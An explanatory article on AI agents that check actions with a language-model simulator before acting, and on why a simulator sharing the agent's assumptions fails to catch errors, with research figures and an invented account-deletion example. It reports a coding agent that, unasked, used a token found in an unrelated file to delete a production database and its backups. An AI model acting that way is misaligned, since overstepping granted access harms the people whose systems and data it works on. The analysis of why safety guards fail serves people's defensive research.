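# When an AI agent and the simulator that checks its actions share the same assumptions

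## How an agent uses a simulator to check an action

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to act, such as by running shell commands, querying and changing a database, or clicking through web pages. It reads the result of each step before choosing the next. Some steps, such as deleting a record or sending an email, are hard to undo, so developers have looked for ways to check an action before the agent takes it.

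An agent can check an action by simulating it first. A language model receives the proposed action and writes out what the environment would probably return, such as terminal output, a database's reply or the next screen. A model in this role is a simulator, though papers also call it a world model or an emulator. If the predicted result looks acceptable, the agent takes the action in the real environment. This procedure is called a pre-action check, and it is appealing because the simulation changes nothing in the real environment.

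The result of a command depends on files, records and people that neither the agent nor the simulator has observed. These unobserved facts are called the hidden state. To predict the result, the simulator has to guess at them. Its guesses, called the filled-in state, come largely from its prior, which is what the model treats as likely before it has evidence about the case at hand. The agent and the simulator often belong to the same model family, meaning they share a developer, a base model or a training lineage, and sometimes they are the same model. The simulator may then make the same wrong assumption as the agent and approve the mistaken action.

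### The check, step by step

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, a survey of simulators that work in text, define such a simulator as a function. It takes a state $s_t$ and a candidate action $a_t$ and returns a written description of the state that would follow:

$$\hat{s}_{t+1} = M(s_t, a_t)$$

The hat marks a prediction. The paper defines $s_t$ as the state visible to the agent, so the function does not take hidden state as input, even though the real environment's response depends on it.

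A check needs more than the function. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the full loop as an algorithm, which runs roughly as follows.

1. The agent reads the task, the latest observation and the history so far, and proposes an action.
2. A guard intercepts the action and sends it to the simulator, along with the context and a list of safety policies.
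3. The simulator predicts the consequences. In this version it returns a verdict (risky or not), the policies it expects the action to break, and a short written reason.
4. A gate reads the prediction and admits or blocks the action.
5. An admitted action runs, and its real result joins the history. A blocked action goes back to the agent with the feedback, and the agent proposes another.

Each revision goes through the check again from the start, even if the agent changed only one argument. A budget limits the number of rounds, and the developer decides beforehand what happens when the budget runs out or the prediction request fails.

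Some systems give the prediction less power. Zhao and colleagues also test an advisory arrangement, in which the agent decides whether to consult the simulator and may ignore the answer. A wrong prediction of safety can still cause harm in this arrangement. In one recorded run of a digital office task, the agent received a prediction of zero risk and carried out the action it had already prepared, without further verification.

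Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) built *SafePred*, a guard for agents that operate a computer through its screen, to catch delayed harm. In their motivating example, an agent setting up a Python project changes the Python version in the machine's base environment to get the code running. The project now works, but package managers and system services that relied on the old version break, and repairing them may require reinstalling the system.

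SafePred's simulator receives a condensed text version of the screen, the candidate action, the task, the safety policies, up to seven recent steps and the agent's current plan. It separately predicts the action's immediate effect on the screen and its longer-term effects, such as whether it creates an irreversible obstacle. It then lists the policies that the action would violate. A fixed rule converts this list into a risk score, and the action passes if the score is no higher than a set threshold. Otherwise, the agent receives written guidance and revises its next step and its plan.

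The agent's plan is the input that most needs checking. If the plan rests on a wrong assumption, the simulator treats that assumption as part of the situation and may base its prediction on it. Besides a shared prior, this is a second way the simulator can end up with the agent's mistake, and it can happen even when the two models are unrelated.

In both of these systems, the same model predicts the consequences and assesses them, but other designs separate the two tasks. Li and colleagues describe WAC, a web agent in which the simulator predicts the outcome of each candidate action and a separate judge assigns a confidence to it. If every candidate falls below a threshold, the low-confidence actions go back to the agent with the judge's reasons. They also describe systems that rank candidates instead of approving or rejecting a single one. A software agent might write several patches, have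 the simulator produce an imaginary test report for each, and run the real tests only on the patch with the best report. A separate judge can catch a bad inference from the predicted result, but it has no more information about the hidden state than the simulator had.

### An example: deleting unused accounts

In an invented example, an administrator asks an agent to delete every account that nobody has used for a year. The agent looks up the layout of the accounts table and finds a column for the last login. A quick count shows that some of the last-login fields are empty. Without looking at the rows themselves, the agent reasons that an empty field means the account was never used and should be deleted. It then writes a single command to delete every account whose last login is more than a year old or whose last-login field is empty.

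The guard intercepts the command and passes it to the simulator with the history. The simulator now has the column names, the count, the command and the agent's remark about empty fields, but not the rows. A database's reply to a delete command depends on the rows, so the simulator makes up ten accounts, all belonging to people who either left the company or signed up and never came back. Removing those ten would lock nobody out. The simulator therefore predicts ten deletions and no harm, and the gate lets the command run.

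The real table also holds the accounts that programs use to run the nightly backup. These programs sign in with a cryptographic key, and this system doesn't update the last-login field when a program signs in this way, so the field is empty even though the accounts are used every night. The command deletes these accounts along with the rest, and the backup stops.

| Item | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|
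| The table has a last-login column, and some fields in it are empty | Observed | The agent's own queries |
| An empty field means that nobody has ever used the account | Assumed | The agent, and then the simulator |
| The command matches ten accounts, all dormant and all human | Invented | The simulator |
| The deletion does no harm | Predicted from the invented rows | The simulator |
| The backup accounts sign in by key and have empty last-login fields | Hidden | The real table, which neither model read |

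The simulator reasoned correctly from a wrong assumption about the table's rows. If the table had held ten dormant human accounts, deleting them would have been harmless. A simulator with better logic but the same assumption about what an accounts table contains would have made the same prediction. The prediction was also easy to mistake for a real query result, because it was formatted as a database reply with a definite number in it. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) describes the general danger: "an inaccurate future can make an unsafe action appear acceptable".

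Many real systems have accounts that belong to programs. If the simulator had included one among the rows it invented, it would have predicted trouble. It would still have been guessing about the actual table, but the prediction might have led the agent to check. The value of simulating an action in a case like this depends on whether the simulator fills in the missing information differently from the agent, so the choice of model for the simulator matters.

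### One model or two

Li and colleagues distinguish three ways of coupling the agent and the simulator. A single model can play both roles, using one prompt to choose an action and another to predict a result. The two can also share a base model, with separate prompts or separate adapters (small sets of extra weights trained for one role). Or they can be entirely separate models, with a dedicated simulator that any agent can query.

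The advantages of using one model as both agent and simulator are that both roles describe the environment in the same terms and the developer has only one model to run. One objection is that when developers train the shared model to act better, its prediction errors feed directly into the updates that shape its behaviour. Another is that acting and predicting compete for the model's capacity during training, often without anyone noticing.

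Separate models avoid both problems. Developers can scale each one independently, and one simulator can serve many agents. However, the agent must read states in exactly the form the simulator writes them, and small differences in vocabulary or level of detail can degrade the predictions without any visible failure. A common base with separate adapters or prompts keeps a single description of states and still allows each role its own training signal, but the developer then has to balance two training objectives. Li and colleagues do not name a best design in advance. They consider full sharing the efficient choice when the agent is the simulator's only user, and separation worthwhile when researchers want to test the simulator or reuse it elsewhere.

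This account omits correlated errors, which are errors that two models make on the same cases more often than their accuracies and chance would predict. The account-deletion case is an example. The omission matters most for live checks. Both objections to sharing concern problems that arise during training, so neither applies to a developer who simply prompts a finished model twice. According to the survey, that developer gets a cheap simulator that uses the same language as the agent, with almost no drawback. The drawback becomes apparent only when one considers how often the simulator would object to the agent's mistakes.

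Separate models can still be related. Two models of different sizes from one developer count as separate in the survey's scheme, but they may have learned from much the same data. SafePred's main experiments used unrelated models, with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the agent and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max as the simulator.

### Simulators in use

The practice of using a language model in place of an agent's tools goes back to ToolEmu, a 2023 framework for testing agents for dangerous behaviour without building every tool or putting real systems at risk. One language model writes the tools' outputs, and another assesses how the agent behaved. One mode deliberately steers the invented situation towards trouble. Made-up outputs do little harm in a test, since any plausible balance will do for a bank account that does not exist. A live check uses the same technique, but its prediction has to be correct for one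 particular machine or database.

LangChain, whose open-source framework many developers use to build agents, offers a tool emulator of this kind. It intercepts the agent's tool calls and returns results that a language model makes up, instead of running the real tools. According to *ToolEmulatorOptions*, LangChain's reference page for the JavaScript version, the emulator's model "Defaults to agent model". LangChain's source code does the same, although a comment in the file names Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the default. If a developer picks a different model and it fails to start, the emulator logs an error and uses the agent's model, so the agent and emulator can share a model even when the developer chose separate ones.

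This emulator receives the tool's name, its description and the arguments of the call, along with a request for a realistic response and some variation. It does not receive the history. In the account-deletion case, it would receive the delete command, including the clause about empty fields, but none of the agent's reasoning. Any agreement between the agent and the emulator would then have to come from the command itself or from the model's prior.

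In the Python version, the simulator instead defaults to Claude Sonnet 4.5 whatever model the agent runs on, according to LangChain's reference. With that default, the simulator and the agent would share a model family only if the agent also ran on a Claude model. LangChain has deprecated the default and tells developers to specify a model themselves.

LangChain's *Prebuilt middleware*, the guide to these components, lists the emulator as a testing tool, so it is not a live check. A separate component, "Auto mode", uses a decision model to block risky calls. Under the JavaScript default, a developer gets the shared arrangement just by leaving one setting blank.

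Researchers who study live checks have also run the agent and simulator on the same model. Zhao and colleagues did this by default for each of the four models in their main comparison, so that differences between model families wouldn't affect their comparison of ways to use a prediction. In a separate experiment, they paired a Qwen agent with simulators from Google and DeepSeek. Sharing a model is thus the default in a widely used toolkit and a leading experiment, but this doesn't show how many deployed agents work this way.

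Most of these simulators are general-purpose models with a suitable prompt. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), from Alibaba, describes one that its developers trained for the job. It comes in two sizes, with 35 billion and 397 billion parameters, and covers seven kinds of environment: tool calls, web search, terminals, software engineering, Android phones, web pages and desktop operating systems. At each turn it predicts the next observation,

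$$\hat{o}_{t+1} = f_\theta(c,\, o_{\le t},\, a_{\le t}),$$

from a prompt $c$, the observations so far and the actions so far, including the one under consideration; $\theta$ stands for the trained weights. The prompt can describe the starting state, such as the installed packages and the free disk space. The simulator has to supply whatever that description and the history leave out.

The team trained the model in three stages on more than ten million recorded interactions with real environments. In the first stage, it learned to continue such recordings, along with texts on subjects like law, medicine and cybersecurity. In the second, it trained on about 7,000 examples in which written reasoning comes before the prediction. The last stage was reinforcement learning, with a reward that combined automatic correctness checks with scores from a language model that compared the predictions with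 the real output.

The Qwen Team reports two applications of its simulators, and neither uses them to approve or block live actions. In one, the larger simulator simulated about 4,000 environments in the style of OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform, while the team trained a smaller Qwen agent inside them. The agent's score rose from 47.9 to 55.0 on one benchmark of such tasks and from 65.4 to 69.7 on another. The agent and simulator were separate models from the same family, so an agent can evidently learn something about how environments generally behave from a simulator in its own family. But training, like testing, can work even when the simulator invents details, and the gains are not evidence that it would correctly guess the contents of a particular accounts table.

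In the other application, one model is both simulator and agent. The team trained a Qwen model to predict environments, then used it as an agent, and found that it forecast the results of its actions in its written reasoning before acting. In one task, the agent had to configure Postfix, a mail server, to pass certain messages to a mailing-list program, but the server kept rejecting the address as unknown. Postfix checks the recipient before it chooses a delivery route. Before the extra training, the model predicted the opposite order and that correct routing settings would be enough, so it tried one routing setting after another until its time ran out. After the training, it predicted the order correctly, added the addresses to the list of known recipients, and passed the task's tests.

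In the failed run, one wrong belief about Postfix produced both the action and the forecast of its result. The mail server returned an error at every attempt, so the agent had evidence against its forecast each time. In the accounts example, however, the delete command would have returned a success message, and the backup would have failed only hours later.

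## How a simulator fills in files, records and users it has not seen

A simulator has to fill in the contents of any reply it predicts. For example, if the agent proposes a command that lists a directory, the simulator has to write file names in the predicted output. If it has never seen the directory, it writes the names that such directories usually contain.

A real computer that could not read the directory would return an error. A language model generates each piece of its output from the probabilities it assigns to possible continuations, whether or not it has the relevant facts, so when it lacks the real file name, it produces a typical one. A developer could instruct the simulator to write "unknown" instead. But real terminals and databases don't describe their own contents that way, so a simulator trained on recordings of them, as Qwen-AgentWorld was, would have few examples to learn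 from.

Some simulators predict only what an action changes, not the whole next screen. Li and colleagues explain in their survey that this suits webpages, because a page can run to thousands of tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) while a typical action changes only a few elements. This leaves less to guess, but a prediction such as "ten rows deleted" is still a guess about rows the simulator has not seen.

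Ideally, a forecast would take every possible state into account. Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *EnvSimBench*, a test of language models as simulators, use the term belief state for the probabilities of the possible current states given the history $h$. If $b(s)$ is the probability of state $s$, the chance that action $a$ brings the reply $o$ is

$$P(o \mid h, a) = \sum_s b(s)\, P(o \mid s, a).$$

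Each possible state contributes its own likely reply, weighted by the state's probability. A check that asks for one prediction gets only one of these replies. In the account-deletion example, suppose the simulator's prior gives a 20% chance that the table holds accounts used by programs. About four in five predictions would then show a harmless deletion, with no sign of the other possibility. If the system always took the most likely continuation instead of drawing at random, the program accounts might never appear.

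The typical result of a command is also usually success. *False Prophets* (Imgrund, Wimbauer and colleagues, 2026) found that two separately developed simulators were mostly wrong when the output depended on machine state they had not seen, and that both leaned towards predicting success.

### Errors about state and errors about dynamics

A simulator makes a state error when it is wrong about what the environment contains, and a dynamics error when it is wrong about how the environment changes. The mail-server failure described above was a dynamics error because the model was wrong about how Postfix works. The account deletion was a state error because the simulator was wrong about the rows.

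The notation in *EnvSimBench* keeps the two apart:

$$s' = T(s, a;\, \xi), \qquad o = O(s, a;\, \xi)$$

Here $T$ updates the state, $O$ produces the reply, and $\xi$ stands for values that exist only at the moment of execution, such as the current time. A simulator will make mistakes if its version of $T$ is wrong, even when it has a complete copy of the database, or if it has to invent the state $s$, even when its version of $T$ is perfect.

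Better reasoning can in principle correct a dynamics error, which is a mistake about how a program behaves. A widely used program follows the same rules on many machines, manuals describe those rules, and a model can work them out from source code. Better reasoning may not correct a mistake about state, such as which files a machine holds, because two machines can have produced exactly the same history and still hold different files. The simulator receives the same text for both, so it makes the same forecast however long it reasons. If the command is harmless on one machine and destructive on the other, that forecast cannot be right for both.

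Reasoning still helps a little with state. A machine name ending in "prod" suggests a live system, and a careful simulator might use that clue or detect that it lacks a fact it needs. But someone has to check the actual system to get that fact.

An early experiment, *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?* (Wang, Todd and colleagues, 2024), measured dynamics errors nearly on their own by giving GPT-4 the complete state of a text game and an action, and asking for the next state. When something changed, GPT-4 got at most 59.9% of the transitions right. It did better on the direct effects of an action, such as a tap being on after the player turns it on (77.1% at best), than on changes the environment then makes by itself, such as the cup under the tap filling with water (49.7% at best).

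For changes such as a cup filling, GPT-4 wrote out the full state correctly 24.4% of the time without written game rules and 44.1% of the time with rules that a language model had written from the game's code. GPT-4 is now an old model and these figures are of historical interest, but they fit the idea that a simulator can predict changes more accurately when it is given written rules.

### Accuracy in five text environments

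*From Word to World* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper that shares several authors with the survey, compared environments where the simulator had the starting state with environments where it did not. The environments included ALFWorld, a household described in text; SciWorld, a set of science tasks; TextWorld, a family of text adventures; WebShop, an imitation online shop; and StableToolBench, a collection of calls to a wide range of software tools and their responses.

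The team tested seven commercial models using prompts alone, first with no examples and then with three. It also fine-tuned two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, on records of these environments. The records came from GPT-4o acting as an agent, with 40,000 runs each for the household, science and adventure environments and 70,000 for the shop. For StableToolBench, the team used a public set of 160,000 single exchanges. A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the real next state exactly and correctly indicated whether the task was complete.

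| Environment | Full starting state supplied | Prompted, no examples | Prompted, three examples | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Yes | 35.1–64.7% | 56.9–77.0% | 99.7–99.9% |
| SciWorld | Yes | 13.1–56.8% | 49.0–73.1% | 98.6% |
| TextWorld | No | 0–17.7% | 11.4–49.1% | 70.5–70.6% |
| WebShop | No | 46.1–58.8% | 56.7–66.1% | 77.2–79.1% |
| StableToolBench | No | 0% | 0% | 48.9–49.3% |

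The fine-tuned models were close to perfect in the two environments where they received a full description of the starting state, and well short of perfect in the other three. Li and colleagues give the contents of a closed drawer as an example of hidden state. In ALFWorld, the text the agent reads may never mention those contents, but the simulator's starting description can. With that description, a model of seven or eight billion parameters can learn whatever else it needs to simulate a small household.

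The environments are hard to compare directly because they also differ in size and in how many ways the same result can be worded. TextWorld can describe one state in several forms, so its figures understate how well the models predicted the state. WebShop doesn't fit the pattern for prompted models, which scored higher there than in TextWorld even though the catalogue was hidden. This is probably because many of the shop's pages can be predicted from the page before.

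The zeros on StableToolBench do not mean that every simulated response was useless. The survey points out that a textual environment rarely has a single right next state, but exact matching accepts only one. If a weather tool returned 17 degrees, a prediction of 18 degrees fails, and so does a prediction of 17 degrees with the fields in a different order.

Li and colleagues also computed a word-level F1 score, which combines the share of predicted words that appear in the real response with the share of the real response's words that appear in the prediction. The prompted models scored only 6% to 14%, while the fine-tuned ones scored about 79%. Fine-tuning can raise both measures by teaching the format of a response, the usual error messages, or facts about the particular tools in the training data, but none of these would give a simulator the contents of a private database it has never read.

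Some of the gain from examples also comes from showing the model the format. GPT-5 scored 13.1% on SciWorld with no examples and 49.4% with three, and three examples are very unlikely to have taught it much science.

The team also let agents act inside the fine-tuned simulators and replayed the same actions in the real environments. In WebShop, agents acting directly in the real shop succeeded on average in 30% of tasks, while actions chosen inside the Qwen-based simulator succeeded in 20% when replayed in the real shop. A simulated shop can invent a product, and actions that depend on that product then fail in the real one. In ALFWorld's household tasks, the drop was only from 62% to 59%.

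### Prediction with the state and the code supplied

Liu and colleagues removed as much hidden state from their test as they could. In each of their 400 cases, the model receives the recorded state of a small software environment, one tool call and the tool's source code. The 167 environments include a fund-management system and a mobile login system. The model must predict the tool's reply and list every change to the stored data. The correct answer comes from running the real code.

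The team tested seven large models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models predicted the resulting state correctly in at least 99% of cases when the call changed nothing, but in only 10% to 23% when it changed something. Accuracy was 36% to 72% for calls with a single change and 0% to 4% for calls with five.

The difficulty of predicting a call's effects depended only partly on the number of changes. One call blocked ten consecutive dates in a booking calendar, and every model whose answer the paper reports got it right because the changes all followed one pattern. Calls that alter several unrelated fields were much harder. For example, confirming a one-time password should change five fields in three records. Even ignoring timestamp errors, six of the seven models missed at least one of those fields or gave it a wrong value. Qwen's model identified all five and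 failed only because its guess at the time of the call was off by 34 seconds.

A wrong timestamp would rarely matter to a pre-action check, so exact matching makes simulators look somewhat worse than they would be at checking actions. But such values appeared in only about a quarter of the failures on calls with three or more changes. A more worrying error was leaving out newly created records, such as the log entry a tool writes when somebody returns equipment. On those same calls, models omitted new records in 68% to 79% of the failures where there were any to predict.

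The simulator often predicted the right reply even when it got the stored data wrong. Four of the seven models predicted the reply perfectly in 50% to 64% of their failures on calls with three or more changes. A gate that checks only for a reply such as "equipment returned successfully" would miss these errors.

Some models filled in state even though the real state was in the prompt. In one case, the models had to predict the result of marking a task as completed, and the supplied data listed the task as "in progress". DeepSeek's model treated the task as already complete and predicted an error. Liu and colleagues suggest that its general knowledge of task-management software, which often guards against completing a task twice, overrode the data. In the equipment case, four models from four different developers gave the item the same plausible status, which appears nowhere in the tool's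 code. In another case, three models treated valid map coordinates as invalid.

Extended reasoning fixed few of the errors, although it could have fixed most of them because the prompt contained almost everything needed for a correct answer. When the team switched it on, the models' accuracy on state-changing calls was 19% to 25%. DeepSeek's model improved from 10% to 19%, but none of the others gained as much as three percentage points.

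Training helped more. A model with only four billion parameters, fine-tuned on about 6,000 examples, predicted the resulting state correctly in 45.3% of all 400 cases, compared with 42.3% for the best large model without extended reasoning. Its accuracy was 80% on calls with a single change but only 2% on calls with five. In a separate comparison, adding written reasoning to 5,000 training examples lowered the overall score from 35.0% to 30.3%.

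Stronger models may do much better at tracing code, since the information is there to use.

### Rules hidden inside a company's systems

State and dynamics are hard to separate in business software, because each company adds its own rules. In *World of Workflows*, Gupta, Li and colleagues (2026) built a test environment on ServiceNow, a platform for running a company's IT services. It contains more than 4,000 business rules and 55 active workflows, programs that start automatically when certain records change. The agent sees the replies to its own tool calls but not the workflows.

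In one example, the agent has to assign two pieces of equipment to a user whose security clearance is high enough for both. The first assignment leaves the user with more than three items, which triggers a workflow that lowers the user's clearance by one level. The lower clearance triggers a second workflow, which removes any equipment that now requires more clearance than the user has, even though the agent has received only success messages.

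A workflow like this is part of the dynamics because it governs how records change, but it is as hidden from a simulator as the contents of a table. Even complete general knowledge of ServiceNow would not let the simulator deduce that this company lowers a user's clearance at the fourth item.

Gupta and colleagues asked models to predict the audit log of an action, which lists each changed field with its old and new value. The score was the number of entries that appeared in both the predicted and the real log, divided by the number that appeared in either. The models scored below 30%. They tended to predict too few changes. For example, creating a support ticket also adds rows to a separate metrics table, and the models missed these rows. One operation in the paper's appendix produced 88 log entries across four tables.

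Strict scoring accounts for part of this, as it does in *EnvSimBench*. According to the paper, models confused a readable name with the database's internal identifier in nearly three-quarters of the errors. An invented identifier is a wrong prediction, but it doesn't necessarily hide any harm.

A second test shows how much worse the agents themselves performed without the missing information. On 50 longer tasks, agents received either ordinary tool replies alone or those replies plus the real audit log after every action. The table gives the share of tasks they completed without breaking a constraint.

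| Agent | Tool replies only | With the audit log |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 2% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 6% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8% | 14% |

There were only 50 tasks, so 2% is one task and the smaller differences mean little. Every agent did better with the log, and Sonnet did much better. But the best agent still failed 70% of the time when it could see the real changes, so hidden information was only one of its problems. The log is also available only after the action, so a check that runs before the action would have to predict it, and the models predicted such changes poorly.

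### Simulated users

To predict how a person will reply to an email or a customer-service message, the simulator has to guess what the recipient knows, wants and will tolerate, because none of that is on record.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 real people. Both groups played customers in the same 165 airline and retail tasks from τ-bench, a standard test of customer-service agents, and dealt with the same GPT-5.2 agent.

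The simulated customers were easier to serve. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49.0% of its turns contained polite wording, compared with 15.3% of people's turns. Only 1.0% of its turns were short, compared with 29.0% of people's. Simulators tended to supply names, email addresses and order numbers at once, whereas people gave them out gradually. When a conversation went badly, people were more likely to complain and make accusations, while simulators often calmly tried another approach.

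This changed the agent's measured success rate, which was 63.6% with real people and up to 77.8% with simulated users. Most of the general-purpose simulators gave the agent a higher success rate than people did. Four models trained specifically to imitate users or human conversation gave lower rates than people did. Zhou and colleagues attribute the lower rates to trouble following the role-play instructions rather than to greater realism.

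The study combined behaviour, task results and ratings of the agent into an index from 0 to 100. People compared with other people scored 92.7, and the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. Outside OpenAI's GPT series, more capable models did not reliably simulate users more realistically.

*Lost in Simulation* (2026) also found that simulated users were more polite, using polite expressions in 39.2% of their turns, compared with 19.9% for real users. They asked questions about twice as often, too. But both groups wrote a similar number of words per turn, so the finding that simulators rarely write short messages may depend on the set-up.

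The two studies also differ on whether a better prompt helps. In *Lost in Simulation*, asking simulated users to be less polite narrowed the gap for some groups that the simulators had matched badly. Zhou and colleagues wrote a prompt based on their own findings and tried it with GPT-5 mini on 50 tasks. Some features moved closer to human behaviour, but the overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, apparently because adjusting one trait disturbs others.

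The human data also have limits. Participants in the larger study were role-playing, and most were English speakers in the United States. Someone pretending to have lost a booking may be more patient than someone who has lost one, which would make the real gap larger than the measured one.

Both studies used simulated users to test agents, so applying their results to pre-action checks is an inference, though a fairly direct one. A simulator that predicts a customer's reply to a message refusing a refund will probably produce a reasonable person who accepts the explanation, so a check based on that prediction will tend to approve the message. Even a simulator that matched the average customer could still be wrong about the particular customer who receives the message.

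### An agent that guessed about a database

An agent can act on the same kind of guess without a simulator. PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental companies, lost its production database this way on 24 April 2026, the date given in the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* entry. Production is the live system that customers use. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a task in staging, a separate copy for testing.

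Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing* reports founder Jer Crane's account. The agent encountered mismatched login credentials and decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage, at the hosting company Railway. It searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and did not know it could also delete data. The deletion took nine seconds and also removed the backups.

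Mahmoud Abdelwahab confirmed on Railway's blog that the agent had used a token stored on the user's machine to delete a production volume, and that Railway's system carried out the request as it would any other with a valid token. Railway later recovered the data.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect staging only. It had not checked whether the environments shared the volume or read Railway's documentation. This explanation is weak evidence of what led to the command, because a language model will write a plausible explanation whether or not it matches the earlier computation. The action is better evidence. The agent deleted a production volume while working on staging, and nobody had asked it to delete anything.

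The incident involved both kinds of error. Railway kept a volume's backups on the volume itself, and its documentation said that wiping a volume deletes them. Deletion through the programming interface was immediate, although the company's dashboard allowed 48 hours to undo the same action. Both are facts about dynamics that a simulator with enough information about Railway could have predicted. Crane blamed Railway's design more than the agent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds*. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to the programming interface, as Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* reports.

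Whether this volume held production data was a fact about the system's state. The delete request identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits, which did not reveal what was stored there. The published accounts mention no simulated check, so any claim about what one would have predicted is an inference. A simulator given the request and a history about repairing staging would have had little basis for predicting that the volume held live customer records. Even with complete information about backups and delays, it could still have predicted the loss of some test data.

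## Why related models tend to invent the same details

A pre-action check can miss a mistake when the simulator makes the same wrong guess as the agent. The two models may make the same guess because they learned from the same text, because their developers trained both to give typical answers, or because the simulator reads the agent's account of the situation and continues it.

### Shared training data

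Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, a stage they call pretraining. Models in one family usually learn from much the same collection, and different developers' collections overlap because they all draw on the public web. If most descriptions of databases in this text treat an empty last-login field as a sign that nobody ever signed in, models trained on it will tend to do the same. Likewise, if few people write about the accounts that run backups, few models will expect to find such accounts in a table.

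How often two models agree depends on how concentrated their prior is. Suppose both models give explanation $i$ of the empty fields the probability $p_i$, and each picks an explanation at random according to those probabilities. The chance that they pick the same one is

$$P(\text{same}) = \sum_i p_i^2.$$

Suppose the agent and the simulator both assign a 70% probability to "nobody ever used the account", 20% to "the system only recently began recording logins" and 10% to "a program uses the account". They will agree 54% of the time. If the agent has already settled on "nobody ever used the account", the simulator will make the same assumption 70% of the time.

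The formula has no term for who built the models, so two unrelated models with these probabilities would agree as often as two copies of one model. Belonging to the same family therefore matters only to the extent that it makes their priors more alike.

### Shared post-training

After pretraining, developers train the model further to follow instructions and give answers that people rate highly. This post-training can narrow the range of what the model writes. If people rate familiar answers higher than odd ones, the model becomes more likely to give familiar answers.

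One simple way to represent the narrowing is to square each probability and rescale the results so that they add up to one. The 70%, 20% and 10% above become about 91%, 7% and 2%, and the chance of agreement rises from 54% to 83%. The ranking of the explanations stays the same, but the model chooses a lower-ranked one much less often. Squaring is only an illustration, since the real amount of narrowing will differ between models and tasks.

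Developers often put all the models in a family through similar post-training, so these models may also share more specific habits. One could be the tendency of simulators to write unusually polite customers. An agent with the same habit would predict a polite reply after refusing a refund, and the simulator would produce one.

### The agent's own account of the situation

Even models with quite different priors can agree, because the simulator's prompt often contains the agent's beliefs, as with the agent's plan in SafePred. In *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (2025), a language model wrote realistic feedback without any data from the real test system, using only the interaction history, tool descriptions, a sample task record and the reply format. Developers want feedback that fits the history when they are training an agent. In a pre-action check, however,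 the history may include the agent's mistake, and the feedback will then fit that mistake too.

The ten dormant users in the accounts example followed naturally from the agent's remark about empty fields. A simulator from any developer could have invented them, because every language model learns to continue a text consistently. Choosing a simulator from another model family therefore does little to reduce agreement from this source.

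This can happen even when the simulator receives only the agent's command and not its reasoning, because the command alone can imply details about the system. A command to delete a folder named "old_copies" implies that the folder holds old copies, and a command to install a package implies that the package exists.

The base prompt in *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) forbids the simulator to invent files, identifiers or values unsupported by its workspace. The workspace holds knowledge reconstructed from recordings of the real environment, so the simulator has a source of information besides the agent's account. The prompt makes an exception for existing content that the real environment would reveal but the simulator cannot determine. In that case the simulator should "produce plausible content in the observed format" and record its uncertainty. This rule is reasonable for a simulation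 that has to keep going, but in a check the recorded uncertainty would help only if the gate used both it and the predicted reply.

### Questions about things that do not exist

Researchers have measured how often models agree on made-up concepts, metaphors and names of software packages. None of these experiments compared an agent's guess with a simulator's guess about the files or records on a particular machine, so any conclusion about simulators is an inference.

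In the most direct of these experiments, *Shared Imagination*, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues at Salesforce (2024) asked one language model to write a multiple-choice question about a made-up concept and mark one of the four options as correct. Another model then answered the question in a fresh session. One question, by GPT-4o, asks which celestial event heralds the return of a sage in the "Zorban faith", and the options include an eclipse of twin moons and a rising blue comet. The faith doesn't exist, so the only "correct" answer is the one GPT-4o marked.

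Thirteen models from four families (GPT, Claude, Mistral and Llama 3) each wrote 40 questions on each of 17 college subjects, from accounting to religion, for a total of 8,840. Half were direct questions like the one above. For the other half, the model first wrote a textbook-style paragraph explaining its invented concept, then based the question on it. The answering model did not receive the paragraph.

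On the direct questions, answering models chose the marked option 54% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Every pairing of writer and answerer scored above 25%. Agreement was generally highest when the two models were the same or from the same family, as expected if related models have more similar priors.

On the questions based on an unseen paragraph, agreement rose to 86%, and to 96% for some pairs. The family advantage mostly disappeared, and the same few models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, did slightly better than the rest almost regardless of which model wrote the question.

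These percentages exclude questions that a model refused to answer. Some models often refused the direct questions, but models rarely refused those based on a paragraph. The main exception was Claude 3 Opus, which answered 87% of the paragraph-based questions and 44% of the direct ones.

Zhou and colleagues looked for simpler explanations of the agreement:

- **Answer length.** On the paragraph-based questions, the marked option was the longest of the four more than half the time for most writers. A model that always chose the longest option would beat chance but fall well short of 86%.
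- **Perplexity.** This measures how improbable a piece of text is according to a model. The team had four open models score each option as a reply to the question and took the least surprising one. This matched the marked option for only about a third of the direct questions and roughly half of the others.
- **Order of the options.** The main experiment shuffled the options, so a shared habit of putting the right answer in a certain position cannot explain the result. Restoring the original order raised agreement further, by up to 10% when one model had both written and answered the question.
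- **Human guessers.** Three AI researchers answered 340 of the questions as rationally as they could. They did much worse than the models, though they too did better on the paragraph-based questions.

The human results suggest that the wording of a paragraph-based question reveals part of the answer. That would also explain why model family mattered less, since any capable model can use a clue in the text. The models evidently picked up more from the wording than the three researchers did, but the comparison is weak because the researchers had no special knowledge of the 17 subjects.

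Zhou and colleagues also had each model write five questions in a row. The later questions were easier for other models to answer than the earlier ones, and longer questions were also easier. They conclude that a model's text becomes more predictable to other models as it goes on, although they note that these are correlations. If this holds for agents, a long history of plans and remarks would make an agent's assumptions easier for a simulator to reproduce, even a simulator from another model family. The simulator would also have an advantage over the answering models, because it can usually read that history.

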